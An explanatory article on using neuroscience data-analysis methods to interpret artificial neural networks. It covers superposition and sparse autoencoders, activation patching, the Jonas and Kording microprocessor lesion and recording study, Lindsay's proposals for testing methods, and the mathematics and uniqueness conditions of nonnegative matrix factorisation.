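# Using neuroscience data-analysis methods to interpret artificial neural networks

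## What do neuroscience methods need from a neural network?

Neuroscientists can now record from thousands of neurons at once, and over several decades they have developed statistical methods for finding structure in such recordings. Some methods break a population's activity into a few recurring patterns. Others estimate which signals influence which, or compare the activity that different stimuli evoke. An automatic training procedure sets the numbers inside an artificial neural network, such as an image classifier or language model, so its developers can look up every number and still be unable to explain in ordinary terms how the network arrives at its output. Some researchers in interpretability, the field that seeks such explanations, have borrowed methods from neuroscience. Whether they can use a given method depends on whether the artificial network's activity fits the method's assumptions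 about its data.

### Units, layers and activation matrices

An artificial neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The output is the unit's activation. One common function, ReLU, keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. *Neuron Interpretation*, a Bau Lab course page, gives an example in which a unit with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Its sum is 0.67, which is positive, so its activation is also 0.67. Another unit receives the same inputs but has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.02, so its activation is 0.

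Units are arranged in layers. In a feedforward network, each layer takes its input from earlier layers, and activity passes through once. Convolutional networks, which mostly process images, are feedforward networks that apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. A recurrent network feeds some of its activity back into itself, so its activations at each step depend on those at the previous step.

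Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) at each position. This vector is called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Attention layers move information between positions, so the computation at the word "it" can draw on the noun that "it" refers to. MLP layers process each position separately through a wide layer of units. At the end, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

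A recording session and a run of a model both produce a table with one row per neuron or unit, which for a model is the activation matrix. The numbers here are invented:

| Source | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording session | *time bin* | 0–50 ms | 50–100 ms | 100–150 ms |
| | neuron 1 | 2 spikes | 0 spikes | 5 spikes |
| | neuron 2 | 0 spikes | 1 spike | 1 spike |
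| Run of a language model | *token* | "the" | "old" | "bridge" |
| | unit 1 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 1.57 |
| | unit 2 | −0.08 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

Strip off the labels and most algorithms will accept either half. That makes the methods easy to apply, and easy to misapply.

### Why single units are hard to read

The simplest way to study such a table is one row at a time, finding out what makes a single neuron or unit respond. Sometimes this works very well. Neuroscientists have found cells in the human medial temporal lobe that respond to Jennifer Aniston or to the Sydney Opera House. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) compares these "concept cells" with the "cat neurons" of early vision models.

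Most units respond to more than one concept, and such units are called polysemantic. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review by Bereska and Gavves (2024), gives the example of a unit that responds to both cats and cars. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) of what neuroscience might contribute to safe AI, reports estimates that 0% to 35% of units in language models respond to only one concept, depending on the model and the criterion. Neuroscientists call a similar phenomenon mixed selectivity and view it more favorably. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, by He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), points out that mixed responses give a population a flexible and expressive code, whereas for interpretability researchers they are mainly an obstacle.

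One possible reason that individual units are hard to interpret is that the network represents each feature (a direction or pattern across units that stands for one property of the input) along its own axis, but these axes are rotated away from the units. If so, a method that looks for better axes, with no more axes than units, might be enough. Results on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, partly fit this explanation. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) reports that AlexNet's principal components, the directions along which its activity varies most, are significantly more interpretable than its units.

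Superposition is harder to deal with. On this hypothesis a network stores more features than it has units, as overlapping directions. Bereska and Gavves illustrate it with a toy model, in which a network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list h and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features. If there are five features and only two numbers in h, the five feature directions can be spread evenly over a plane, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours each get a false reading of about 0.31 and the other two get about −0.81. A negative bias b together with ReLU can remove all four errors, and larger weights can restore the true reading, which the bias also lowers. This method fails when several features are active together, so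 it helps only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so spaces with many dimensions have far more room for features.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the compression. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the larger one. From an activation vector a it computes a much longer list of amounts, z = ReLU(W_enc a + b), and then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, a′ = W_dec z. The training objective has two terms:

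‖a − a′‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the amounts and pushes most of them to zero, so that only a few directions account for any one input. The amounts cannot be negative, though the directions may contain negative entries. The idea comes from sparse coding, which the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed in the 1990s to explain the responses of cells in the visual cortex.

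He et al. point out that neuroscientists looking for the hidden factors behind a recording usually assume there are fewer factors than neurons, while an SAE assumes there are more. If superposition is widespread in a model, a method that returns a handful of components can at best describe broad patterns of shared activity, not list the model's features.

### Observation and intervention

These methods are all observational. They can establish that an activation correlates with some property of the input, but not that it affects the network's output. In mouse studies cited by He and colleagues, researchers could read out visual stimuli and behavioural state from neural populations all over the brain, though such information does not always affect behaviour. To find out whether an activation affects the output, a researcher has to intervene by deliberately changing an activation or a weight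 and observing how the output changes.

Ablation, the counterpart of a brain lesion, removes a unit, feature or larger component, typically by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. Steering adds or amplifies a feature to push the output in a chosen direction. In 2024, for example, the AI company Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, and the model kept turning conversations back to the bridge.

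Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a network into another. In Bereska and Gavves's example, a prompt about the Colosseum leads the model to answer "Rome", and a prompt about the Eiffel Tower leads it to answer "Paris". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt and stores its activations. She then runs the Eiffel Tower prompt twice, first unchanged as a baseline and then with one activation replaced by its stored counterpart. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the stored activation was sufficient to carry the location. Copying an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run tests whether the original activation was necessary. Both tests can mislead, because other components may compensate for the disturbed one, and because the intervention can put the network into a state that no real input would produce, in which case a broken output is little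 evidence of how the network normally works.

### What differs between brains and models

Artificial units are far simpler than neurons, but Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that this need not matter. She proposes using artificial networks to test neuroscience's tools. For that purpose, a network only has to produce data that satisfy the method's assumptions, even if it does not work like a brain. Similarly, one method can be used on two species whose brains solve a task differently. Her condition is just as useful to someone who wants to understand the artificial network itself, because they can check each assumption instead of asking how closely the network resembles a brain.

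Researchers can record a neural network more completely than most brains. Recording every neuron of an animal individually is feasible only in very small creatures, such as the worm *C. elegans* and the zebrafish, and the largest recordings in mice that Mineault and colleagues mention reach about a million neurons. In a model, a researcher can record every unit for millions of inputs and return to the same units later, and other laboratories can study them too. For example, in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, mentions a unit in the vision model InceptionV1 that he and his collaborators all know as a car detector. When an analysis of a brain recording fails to make sense, the cause may be an input from some unrecorded region. Lindsay notes that this can't be the explanation for a network whose every unit has been recorded.

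Cortical neurons are noisy and respond differently each time the same stimulus is presented. Neuroscientists have put much effort into estimating the underlying signal from few trials. Most artificial networks are deterministic, so all the variation in an activation matrix comes from the inputs the researcher chose. This rules out some analyses, such as noise correlations, which measure how far two neurons fluctuate together while the stimulus stays the same. A researcher could add noise to the network, but Lindsay expects the choice of noise to strongly affect the result, and the network would not have needed it to function.

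Feedforward networks have no time axis. Recurrent networks do, though it usually advances in discrete steps. Transformers have two orderings that might pass for time, the sequence of tokens and the sequence of layers, but neither behaves like time in a neural recording. Mineault and colleagues observe that a transformer has no natural description as a single state evolving over time, which is what many of the strongest neuroscience methods analyse. Lindsay lists the study of oscillations among the analyses that are hard to reproduce in artificial networks. Granger causality tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another, so researchers must define "past" before they can use it.

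The entries of a transformer's residual stream can be positive or negative, and many MLP layers use functions smoother than ReLU that let small negative values through. Lindsay's description of artificial neurons' activity as "usually non-negative", and therefore comparable to a firing rate, holds for layers with ReLU but is otherwise outdated. Nonnegative matrix factorisation can't be applied to activations with negative values without changing the data or the method.

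A unit's position means little in most artificial networks. In many parts of the brain, neurons with similar responses lie close together, so even a coarse measurement can be meaningful. A local field potential, for example, is the summed electrical signal from the many cells around an electrode. Lindsay judges this kind of analysis hard to transfer as well. An MLP layer has no tissue for a signal to spread through, and shuffling its units along with their weights doesn't change the output. Convolutional networks are a partial exception because their units keep a position relative to the image.

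The last difference is that researchers can intervene more precisely in a neural network than in a brain. Neuroscientists can silence or stimulate cells, for example with light, but they mostly cannot replace the brain's response to one stimulus with its response to another. Anyone with access to a model's weights can make this replacement exactly, undo it and repeat it. Researchers can therefore directly test a pattern found by an observational method, and they have less excuse than neuroscientists for omitting the test.

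Researchers can adjust several of these properties. Lindsay points out that they can train networks with sparser activity, or with separate excitatory and inhibitory units as in the brain. She also raises the harder problem of unstated assumptions. Evolution and local learning rules shaped the brain, while artificial networks mostly come from gradient descent from a random start. Some tools may work on brains only because of that history. Lindsay treats this as a question for experiment.

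### Why researchers disagree about the benefit

The argument for borrowing neuroscience methods is mostly that the two problems are similar. Mineault and colleagues describe the brain and the trained network as complex systems that nobody designed for transparency, and they say neuroscientists have a head start of several decades. They hope better methods would let people audit models for undesirable behaviour and correct it at the source. A table in their roadmap pairs methods from the two fields, such as stimulation of neurons with ablation and steering. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) goes further on one such pair and calls linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, essentially equivalent to an established technique for analysing brain scans. These parallels show that researchers in the two fields ask similar questions. They are weaker evidence that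 a method new to interpretability would teach researchers anything, and the roadmap's table cites no study of an artificial network for nonnegative matrix factorisation or independent component analysis.

*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) makes a different argument, which is that neuroscience offers 150 years of clinical observations of how language breaks down after brain damage. If disturbing a component of a language model produces the same kinds of error as damage to a particular brain region, the paper takes this as evidence that the two have related functions. Errors that match no human pattern support a narrower conclusion, because the component may still process language in a way that brains do not.

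Mineault and colleagues have doubts about their own proposal. Many neuroscience methods exist to cope with noisy and partial recordings, a problem that models do not have. Other powerful methods suit recurrent systems, but few popular models are recurrent. Interpretability may also have already absorbed most of what neuroscience had to offer, in which case it would be more promising for neuroscience to borrow from interpretability. Olah also leans away from borrowing in his 2021 essay, where he urges his colleagues to exploit the advantages of artificial networks "as ruthlessly as possible". By 2026, however, he was asking neuroscientists for help in a keynote at Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference. In *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), one neuroscientist who attended agrees with him that language models are easier to study than brains but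 reports a cool reception. She thinks this is because people who want to understand intelligent systems in general have largely moved to AI already, and those who stayed want to understand brains.

According to Lindsay, there is little empirical evidence that the standard tools lead quickly to a correct account of any neural system, including the brain. A fair test of the tools requires a system whose workings we can establish independently, and one early attempt used a microprocessor.

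## What happened when the methods were tried on a microprocessor?

The chip was the MOS 6502, which, along with a nearly identical sister chip, powered the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari Video Game System. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied it as a neuroscientist would study a laboratory animal. They recorded its activity while it ran video games, damaged it one part at a time, and analysed the data with methods taught to graduate students in neuroinformatics. Then they compared the results with how the chip works. Nobody can make that comparison for a brain, because it requires independent knowledge of how the system works, known as ground truth.

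Jonas and Kording took the idea from a 2002 critique of molecular biology in which Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. He suggested that biologists would obtain many identical radios, shoot metal particles at them, and note which damaged parts went with which faults. A radio is much simpler than a nervous system, so Jonas and Kording looked for something more complex that engineers still understand completely.

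### A chip with known workings

A team called Visual6502 had already removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out from the images how its 3,510 switching transistors connect. The team used this wiring diagram to build a simulator that gives the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor. Jonas and Kording ran three games on the simulator, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated them as the chip's "behaviours". Each game ran for ten simulated seconds, long enough for more than 250 frames of video.

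A transistor in such a chip is a switch that is either on or off. A few transistors make a logic gate, gates make circuits such as adders, and circuits make up the chip's main modules. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into control signals. These signals switch on the registers, which hold one byte each, and the arithmetic unit, which might add the contents of two registers. The result then goes to a register or back to memory, and the cycle repeats. Jonas and Kording judged each analysis by how close it came to this account, which most computer science undergraduates learn.

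Jonas and Kording also describe their goal using three levels of understanding that the neuroscientist David Marr made famous. A cash register illustrates these levels in an example from He et al., who sort neuroscience methods by the same levels. At the computational level, the machine adds. At the algorithmic level, it adds the rightmost digits first and carries when a sum goes past nine. At the level of implementation, gears or electronic circuits carry out those steps. Jonas and Kording ultimately want to understand all three levels, and especially to explain how small parts give rise to the computation.

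### Damaging and recording single transistors

For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time into the "on" state and checked whether the chip still got far enough to draw the first frame of each game. Damage to 1,565 transistors had no effect, while damage to 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for only one. (The four counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

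Someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that a few dozen of those 186 were Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call this reading "grossly misleading", because the transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that are not specific to any game. The selective effects most likely arise because the three games use somewhat different instructions while starting up, so a fault that disables one instruction stops only the games that need it. A transistor stuck "on" can also corrupt signals elsewhere on the chip, so a failed start does not prove that the transistor's normal contribution was necessary.

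To study single transistors without damaging them, Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a "spike", the term for a neuron's brief electrical pulse. They then plotted each transistor's spike count over the preceding 100 time steps against the brightness of the pixel the chip had most recently sent to the screen. Neuroscientists call this kind of plot a tuning curve and have used it for decades to find out what a cell responds to. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Some had a single preferred brightness and others had more complicated curves, much like cells in the visual cortex.

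Jonas and Kording show five of these transistors, none of which is directly involved in setting pixel brightness. They suspect that the tuning came from differences between stages of the game. If the screen is mostly dark during one stage and the program happens to run a certain routine then, every transistor used in that routine will appear tuned to dark pixels, because its activity and the darkness both depend on the stage of the game.

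Several other analyses gave results that closely resembled brain data. Among 64 transistors, most pairs were only weakly correlated, yet the whole group switched together far more often than independent transistors would. Neurons show the same combination. Jonas and Kording also imitated local field potentials by adding up the switching in each region of the chip. The sums showed rhythms that differed between regions, and their power fell with frequency roughly as a power law. Some neuroscientists interpret such a power law as a sign that a system is organising itself near a critical point, but an engineer would see no reason to describe a games processor that way. The rhythms are by-products of the computation, and their frequencies and locations reveal little about how information flows.

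Even with the complete wiring diagram, an algorithm gave a wrong result. A method for discovering cell types, applied to the part of the chip with three of the registers, sorted the transistors into several groups by their connections. Some groups made sense to an engineer, such as one whose transistors store the circuit's state from one clock cycle to the next. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups reflected a mixture of local and more distant wiring. The diagram was still the most useful dataset, because the simulator could not have been built without it.

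### Links between regions and patterns across the chip

Jonas and Kording next used Granger causality to study which regions of the chip influence which others. The conditional version they used tests whether one region's past helps to predict another region's future after accounting for the histories of all the recorded regions. The data were the summed signals from five places on the chip: two parts of the decoder, the status bits (which record facts about recent results, such as whether a number was zero), the registers, and the accumulator (a special register that holds the results of arithmetic). They divided each game into 100 trials of one millisecond, and the models used the previous 20 time steps to make each prediction.

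| Result of the analysis | Comparison with the chip's design |
|---|---|
| The decoder influences the status bits | Right |
| The decoder influences the registers | Right |
| The registers influence the accumulator | Right |
| The two parts of the decoder communicate (Donkey Kong) | Wrong, they work independently |
| The accumulator does not influence the registers (Pitfall) | Wrong, it does |

Jonas and Kording do not say whether the link from the decoder to the registers is correct, but it agrees with their own description of the chip. So three of the five results are right, though nobody could have told which three without knowing the chip's design. One of the errors may also be less clear-cut, because a wire that can carry data need not carry any in a particular program, and Granger causality can detect only influences that occur during the recording. If Pitfall rarely moved a value from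 the accumulator to the other registers while it was starting up, the analysis described that recording correctly and was wrong only about the chip. A record of the instructions that Pitfall executed would show how often it did this.

The summed signals may have contributed to the false link inside the decoder. Jonas and Kording weighted each transistor by its distance from the centre of a region, using a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a millimetre, so neighbouring regions could pick up some of the same activity. They also object more broadly that even a correct map of influences between five regions would not come close to explaining what any of the regions computes.

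For their last analysis, Jonas and Kording examined all 3,510 transistors at once, using the first 100,000 time steps of each game. They applied nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a table of nonnegative numbers as the product of two smaller ones. One of the smaller tables gave the strength of each component over time, and the other gave each transistor's share in each component. They chose six components because, on inspection, that number gave the most interpretable results.

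They then correlated the six components from Space Invaders with 25 signals inside the chip whose purpose they knew. One component closely followed the clock, the regular pulse that keeps the chip's parts in step. Another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the read-write signal, which indicates whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it. The method had recovered a real feature of the 6502's design, its two-phase clock, without using any prior information about it.

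The result is still less impressive than it sounds. Six components and 25 signals make 150 correlations, and Jonas and Kording say they chose particularly interpretable ones to show. They also needed the labelled signals to interpret the components. A researcher studying an unknown system would have had only six curves and six lists of transistors, and would have had to guess what they represented. The clock is also about the easiest thing to find on the chip. NMF minimises the total error over the whole table, so it favours patterns that many transistors share, and the clock drives activity all over the processor. An adder is essential to the computation but contains few transistors, so leaving it out adds very little to the total error.

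### Was the test fair?

Jonas and Kording conclude that the methods found interesting structure but did not come close to revealing the hierarchy of modules, circuits and gates that explains the chip. More data would not have helped, because they already had complete data. They are also troubled by how normal the results looked. A neuroscientist who found tuned cells, regional rhythms and components that follow a task variable would usually take them as progress, but all of these appeared on the chip and almost none explained anything about how it works.

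"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" acknowledges the experiment's limits. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and the joystick hardware had not been reconstructed. The chip did little more than start each program and draw its opening frames, so no analysis of the recordings could have revealed much of what a processor can do. This probably explains many of the 1,565 cases in which removing a transistor had no effect.

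A more serious limit is that no experiment isolated a single operation. If one program only added numbers and another only copied them between registers, a transistor that mattered for adding but not for copying would be a good candidate for part of the adder. Jonas and Kording agree that the lesion results would have been far more informative if they had controlled the code. They decided against writing special programs because experimenters cannot isolate operations this way in an animal, whose simplest behaviour involves attention, perception and movement at once. That choice is reasonable for a paper about neuroscience, but it leaves open how well the methods work when the experimenter can choose the task freely.

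The methods were also fairly basic. NMF can only add components together, whereas a logic gate's output depends on combinations of inputs, and the procedure does not look for modules within modules. Jonas and Kording call their use of the methods naïve and say that newer ones might do better, particularly any that search for hierarchical structure or combine data from several processors. They also did not use one analysis to design the next. After finding a component that followed the read-write signal, a good laboratory would have tried disturbing the transistors that dominated it to see what happened to memory, which the simulator would have allowed.

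How badly the methods failed also depends on what one expects of them. He and colleagues agree that understanding a system ultimately takes all three of Marr's levels, but they doubt that a single study can address them all and suggest that each study state which level its claims concern. NMF did reasonably well at finding major signals but failed to explain the processor's computation. Probably no one who understood the method would have expected six additive components to show how a processor is organized.

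The misleading results are harder to excuse than the incomplete ones. Tuning curves and lesions each pointed to a specific role that the transistors do not have, and neither result showed any sign of the error. The dissertation *Neurophysiology practice and the complexity of sensory cortex* treats the chip study as an example of overgeneralisation, in which an experimenter records responses to a limited set of stimuli and then describes the cell as if the description held for all others. On this reading, the tuning curve is sound, and the mistake is inferring "a detector of dark pixels" from "active when recent pixels were dark". Better data might have prevented that mistake, such as recordings in which brightness varied independently of the stage of the game, but the experimenter would first have to suspect that the two were being confused.

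The study's implications for other systems are uncertain. The brain evolved, works in parallel and can often make up for damage. The 6502 was designed by a small team, and losing any one of nearly half its transistors breaks all three games. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from one to the other, but they also point out that most of the differences should have made the chip easier to analyse. It is small and deterministic, it has one kind of part, and they could observe and change everything in it. Researchers can also observe and change everything in a trained network, but trained networks, like brains, have no designer who could explain their internal workings.

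### Trained networks as a test bed

This mixture is one reason why Lindsay (2022) prefers artificial networks to the microprocessor for testing the tools of neuroscience. The networks' units work in parallel, roughly as neurons do, and networks trained to recognise objects can predict activity in the visual cortex of primates. If a method fails on such a network, it is therefore harder to blame the failure on the strangeness of the test system. Networks also suit experiments on behaviour. *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2023) argues that a researcher can alter a network's activity and test whether the alteration could cause a given change in behaviour. The lesion study on the chip measured only one behaviour, which was whether a game started.

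Lindsay also argues, more surprisingly, that not knowing the answer helps. Researchers who know how a system works may believe that a method led them to the explanation when they relied partly on what they already knew. The NMF analysis of the chip shows how easily this could happen, since Jonas and Kording chose the number of components by eye and interpreted them with a list of known signals. Testing on human-designed systems also favours methods that find the kind of tidy mechanism people design. A trained network may use a mechanism that nobody has thought of, and a method that revealed one would have passed a much harder test. In place of ground truth, Lindsay proposes what she calls experimentally validated understanding, which requires the analysis to suggest a hypothesis about how the network works and an intervention to support it.

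However, experiments are much better at checking what a method found than at exposing what it missed. Jonas and Kording noticed that the analysis had missed the link from the accumulator to the registers because they knew the processor's design. In a neural network, someone would have to think of testing a link that the analysis had left out. Failures are also more ambiguous in a trained network, because it may have no simple explanation to find. The processor certainly has one, because people wrote it down before they built the chip, so a method that does not find it has fallen short.

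Some neuroscientists suspect this of brains as well as networks. Lindsay quotes a 2019 paper in which Kording and Timothy Lillicrap doubt that many current approaches to the brain can deliver what researchers want. On this view, neuroscientists should largely give up on a simple account of the mechanism and instead describe a system's architecture, its learning rules and the objective it learns to meet. Lindsay has some sympathy for this view. According to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?*, she co-wrote another 2019 paper that recommended explaining the brain through architecture and learning. But she thinks it reasonable to expect some description of a network that is shorter than a list of all its weights and activations. If extensive testing showed that no such description exists, she would consider that an important result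 for neuroscience too.

Lindsay proposes four grades for the outcome of applying a method to a network. The lowest is a null or uninterpretable result. The second is a result that makes sense and offers some intuition but is too vague to act on. The third is an actionable result, which directly helps to design a new experiment. The highest is a result that leads to an experiment whose outcome confirms it.

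She illustrates the procedure with a network that classifies handwritten digits despite various kinds of noise in the images. She uses demixed principal component analysis to find patterns of activity that each follow one aspect of the task. If every pattern mixes the digit with the noise, the result is null. If some patterns follow the digit and others the type of noise, the researcher can hypothesise that the network represents the two separately and does not need the noise patterns to recognise digits. The researcher can then test this by rebuilding a layer's activity without the noise patterns and passing it on to the rest of the network. If the network now classifies more digits correctly, the experiment confirms the hypothesis.

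Lindsay's paper also includes a table of hypothetical grades for three methods on four networks. She filled it in to show the format and ran none of the tests, so the grade of "confirmed" for representational similarity analysis on a digit classifier is not evidence that the method works.

A drawback of the grades is that a result can count as actionable even if the hypothesis it suggests is false. The brightness tuning of the transistors, for example, is actionable because it suggests an obvious experiment, altering a tuned transistor to see whether it controls the brightness of pixels. A method that regularly produces clear but false hypotheses would therefore rank above one that produces nothing. This may be fair as a measure of how much a method stimulates research, since researchers learn something from a refuted hypothesis, but someone deciding which method to trust needs to know how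 often the experiments came out as predicted.

According to The Transmitter, Lindsay proposed at a New York University workshop in March 2023 that neuroscience, AI and neighbouring disciplines merge into one field called "neural systems understanding", and said that neuroscience would probably gain the most. In the abstract of *Testing methods of neural systems understanding*, reproduced by Northeastern University, Lindsay and Bau (2023) argue that applying neuroscience methods to artificial networks would provide a badly needed test of what those methods can do. They consider what the tests could reveal about the methods more important than what they could reveal about networks or brains.

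Such tests can produce results like one from Lindsay's own group, which found units in an image classifier that responded only to certain objects. When the group traced the flow of information, it found that these units had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to identify objects. Tuning curves had been misleading in much the same way for the brightness-tuned transistors, but the image classifier, unlike the microprocessor, had learned its task.

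Researchers tend to publish the analyses that produced something and leave the rest unpublished, so a few striking examples can still give a false picture of how often a method works. Lindsay therefore asks them to decide in advance which methods they will apply to which networks, and to report every outcome. She suggests registering the plan publicly before starting. For a method like NMF, the plan would also have to specify how many components to extract, or at least a rule for choosing the number. Jonas and Kording chose six after looking at the results, which would not meet this requirement.

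## How does nonnegative matrix factorisation split activity into parts?

Jonas and Kording's six components came from a fairly simple optimisation problem. Given an activation matrix A with no negative entries, NMF looks for two smaller tables, W and H, whose product comes as close to A as possible:

minimise ‖A − WH‖² = Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − (WH)ᵢⱼ)², where no entry of W or H is negative

Each column of W is a part, meaning a pattern of activity across the units. Each column of H gives the amount of every part in one input. With 1,000 units, 10,000 inputs and 20 parts, W and H together contain 220,000 numbers, compared with ten million in A. They can approximate A well only if the same patterns recur across many inputs.

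### Parts that only add

Principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering also approximate a data table by a product WH. They differ from NMF only in what W and H may contain, except that PCA also subtracts averages first. *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (Lee and Seung, 1999) compared the three kinds of constraint using 2,429 photographs of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels, with 49 parts each time.

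| Method | Parts (columns of W) | Amounts (columns of H) | Parts found in the faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Any sign, at right angles to one another | Any sign, uncorrelated across inputs | Ghostly whole faces |
| k-means | Any values | One entry is 1, the rest are 0 | Typical whole faces |
| NMF | No negative entries | No negative entries | Noses, mouths and other pieces |

PCA rebuilds a face by adding some whole-face patterns and subtracting others. These patterns cancel much of each other's contribution, so few of them mean anything alone. k-means replaces each face with the nearest of 49 typical faces. NMF can combine several parts but can't subtract any. If a part contained the wrong nose, no other part could remove it, so small parts that suit many faces tend to give a better fit.

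Hoyer (2004) notes in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints* that NMF sometimes fails to split data into parts. He gets better results by explicitly requiring the factors to be sparse, with most entries at or near zero.

### How the computation proceeds

If W stays fixed, finding the best H is a convex problem, with no false minima to get stuck in. The same is true of W if H stays fixed. Most algorithms therefore alternate between the two. Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed the best-known pair of updates:

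H ← H × (WᵀA) / (WᵀWH)

W ← W × (AHᵀ) / (WHHᵀ)

Here × and / work entry by entry. For each input, WᵀA measures how well each part matches the data, and WᵀWH measures how well that part matches the current reconstruction. Where the first is larger, their ratio exceeds 1 and the amount of that part grows. If the reconstruction is perfect, every ratio is 1 and nothing changes.

The updates are a form of gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent replaces H with H − η(WᵀWH − WᵀA), where η is a small step size, and the subtraction can make an entry negative. Lee and Seung instead give each entry its own step size, H/(WᵀWH). The terms without A then cancel, which leaves the product above. As long as W and H start positive, each update multiplies a nonnegative number by a ratio of nonnegative numbers, so no entry can become negative.

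These steps are not small, so Lee and Seung had to prove that they never increase the error. Their proof uses a simpler function that equals the error at the current H and is nowhere below it. The update moves to the lowest point of that function, where the true error can be no higher than before. They also say that repeated updates converge to a locally best solution, but their proof doesn't show this. *On the Convergence of Multiplicative Update Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* points out that nobody had shown that the updates reach even a stationary point, which is a weaker requirement. One difficulty is that an entry that reaches zero stays there, because the updates only multiply it. *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* suggests resetting such an entry to a small positive number whenever raising it would reduce the error, or using an algorithm that updates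 one part at a time and converges much faster.

Each of these algorithms starts from initial values of W and H and changes them only in ways that reduce the error. The problem is not convex in W and H together, so different starts can end in different minima. Finding the lowest minimum is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. The start also matters because two parts that begin with identical values receive identical updates and remain copies of each other. Researchers usually run the algorithm from several random starts or compute one fixed start from the data. A fixed start makes the result reproducible, but it doesn't show whether another start would have led to different parts.

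### When the parts are unique, and when they are not

Quite different parts can fit the same data perfectly, so better optimisation would not remove every ambiguity. An example with four units and two parts shows both possibilities. In the table, W is on the left, H is at the top, and the remaining numbers are their product A.

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
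| *Amount of part 1* | | | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| *Amount of part 2* | | | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

NMF can recover the parts from A alone, up to scale and order. Any two parts that reproduce A exactly must be combinations of the true ones, (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3). Units 3 and 4 are silent in input 1. Because NMF forbids negative values, parts can't cancel each other out, so any part present in input 1 must also leave those units silent and must therefore be a multiple of (2, 1, 0, 0). By the same argument, input 2 shows that the other part is a multiple of (0, 0, 1, 3). Swapping the parts, or doubling one and halving its amounts, leaves A unchanged.

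If W is already correct and every entry of H starts at 1, the update for input 3 has numerators 10 and 10 and denominators 5 and 10. One update gives the amounts 2 and 1, which are exactly right.

If W stays the same but the rows of H become (2, 1) and (1, 2), both inputs mix both parts, and the matrix A has the rows (4, 2), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 6). The true factorisation, W times H, reproduces A with zero error. So does another factorisation, which takes the two columns of A as the parts and the identity matrix as the amounts, so that each input consists of its own part in amount 1. In the true factorisation, units 1 and 2 belong to one part and units 3 and 4 to the other part, while in the other factorisation all four units belong to both parts.

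The ambiguity can remain when there are more inputs than parts. A third input with the amounts (3, 3) would be the sum of the first two, so the false parts would fit it as well. Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, explain the ambiguity geometrically. Each input is a point, and all the points that a set of parts can produce form a cone with the parts as its edges. NMF needs a cone that contains all the inputs and stays within the region where no coordinate is negative. If the inputs leave a gap at the edge of that region, more than one cone can fit. With two parts, data without any zeros always leave such a gap.

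With more parts, the split is not unique if part 1 involves every unit that part 2 involves. A little of part 2 can then be subtracted from part 1 without making any entry negative, and increasing the amount of part 2 makes up for it. The split is also not unique if part 1 is present in every input where part 2 is present. This matters for language, where many properties are nested. All Python code is code, for example, so NMF can't determine how much of the general "code" pattern belongs in the part for Python.

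Donoho and Stodden also give conditions that guarantee a unique answer. Each part must have at least one pixel (or unit) that is active for that part alone, a property called separability, and the data must contain every combination of the parts' possible states. They tested this on 256 drawings of a swimmer with four limbs, each in one of four positions. NMF found all 16 limb positions. But every drawing also contained the same torso, which breaks the conditions. This is another nested case, because the torso was present whenever any limb was, and traces of it appeared in several of the limbs.

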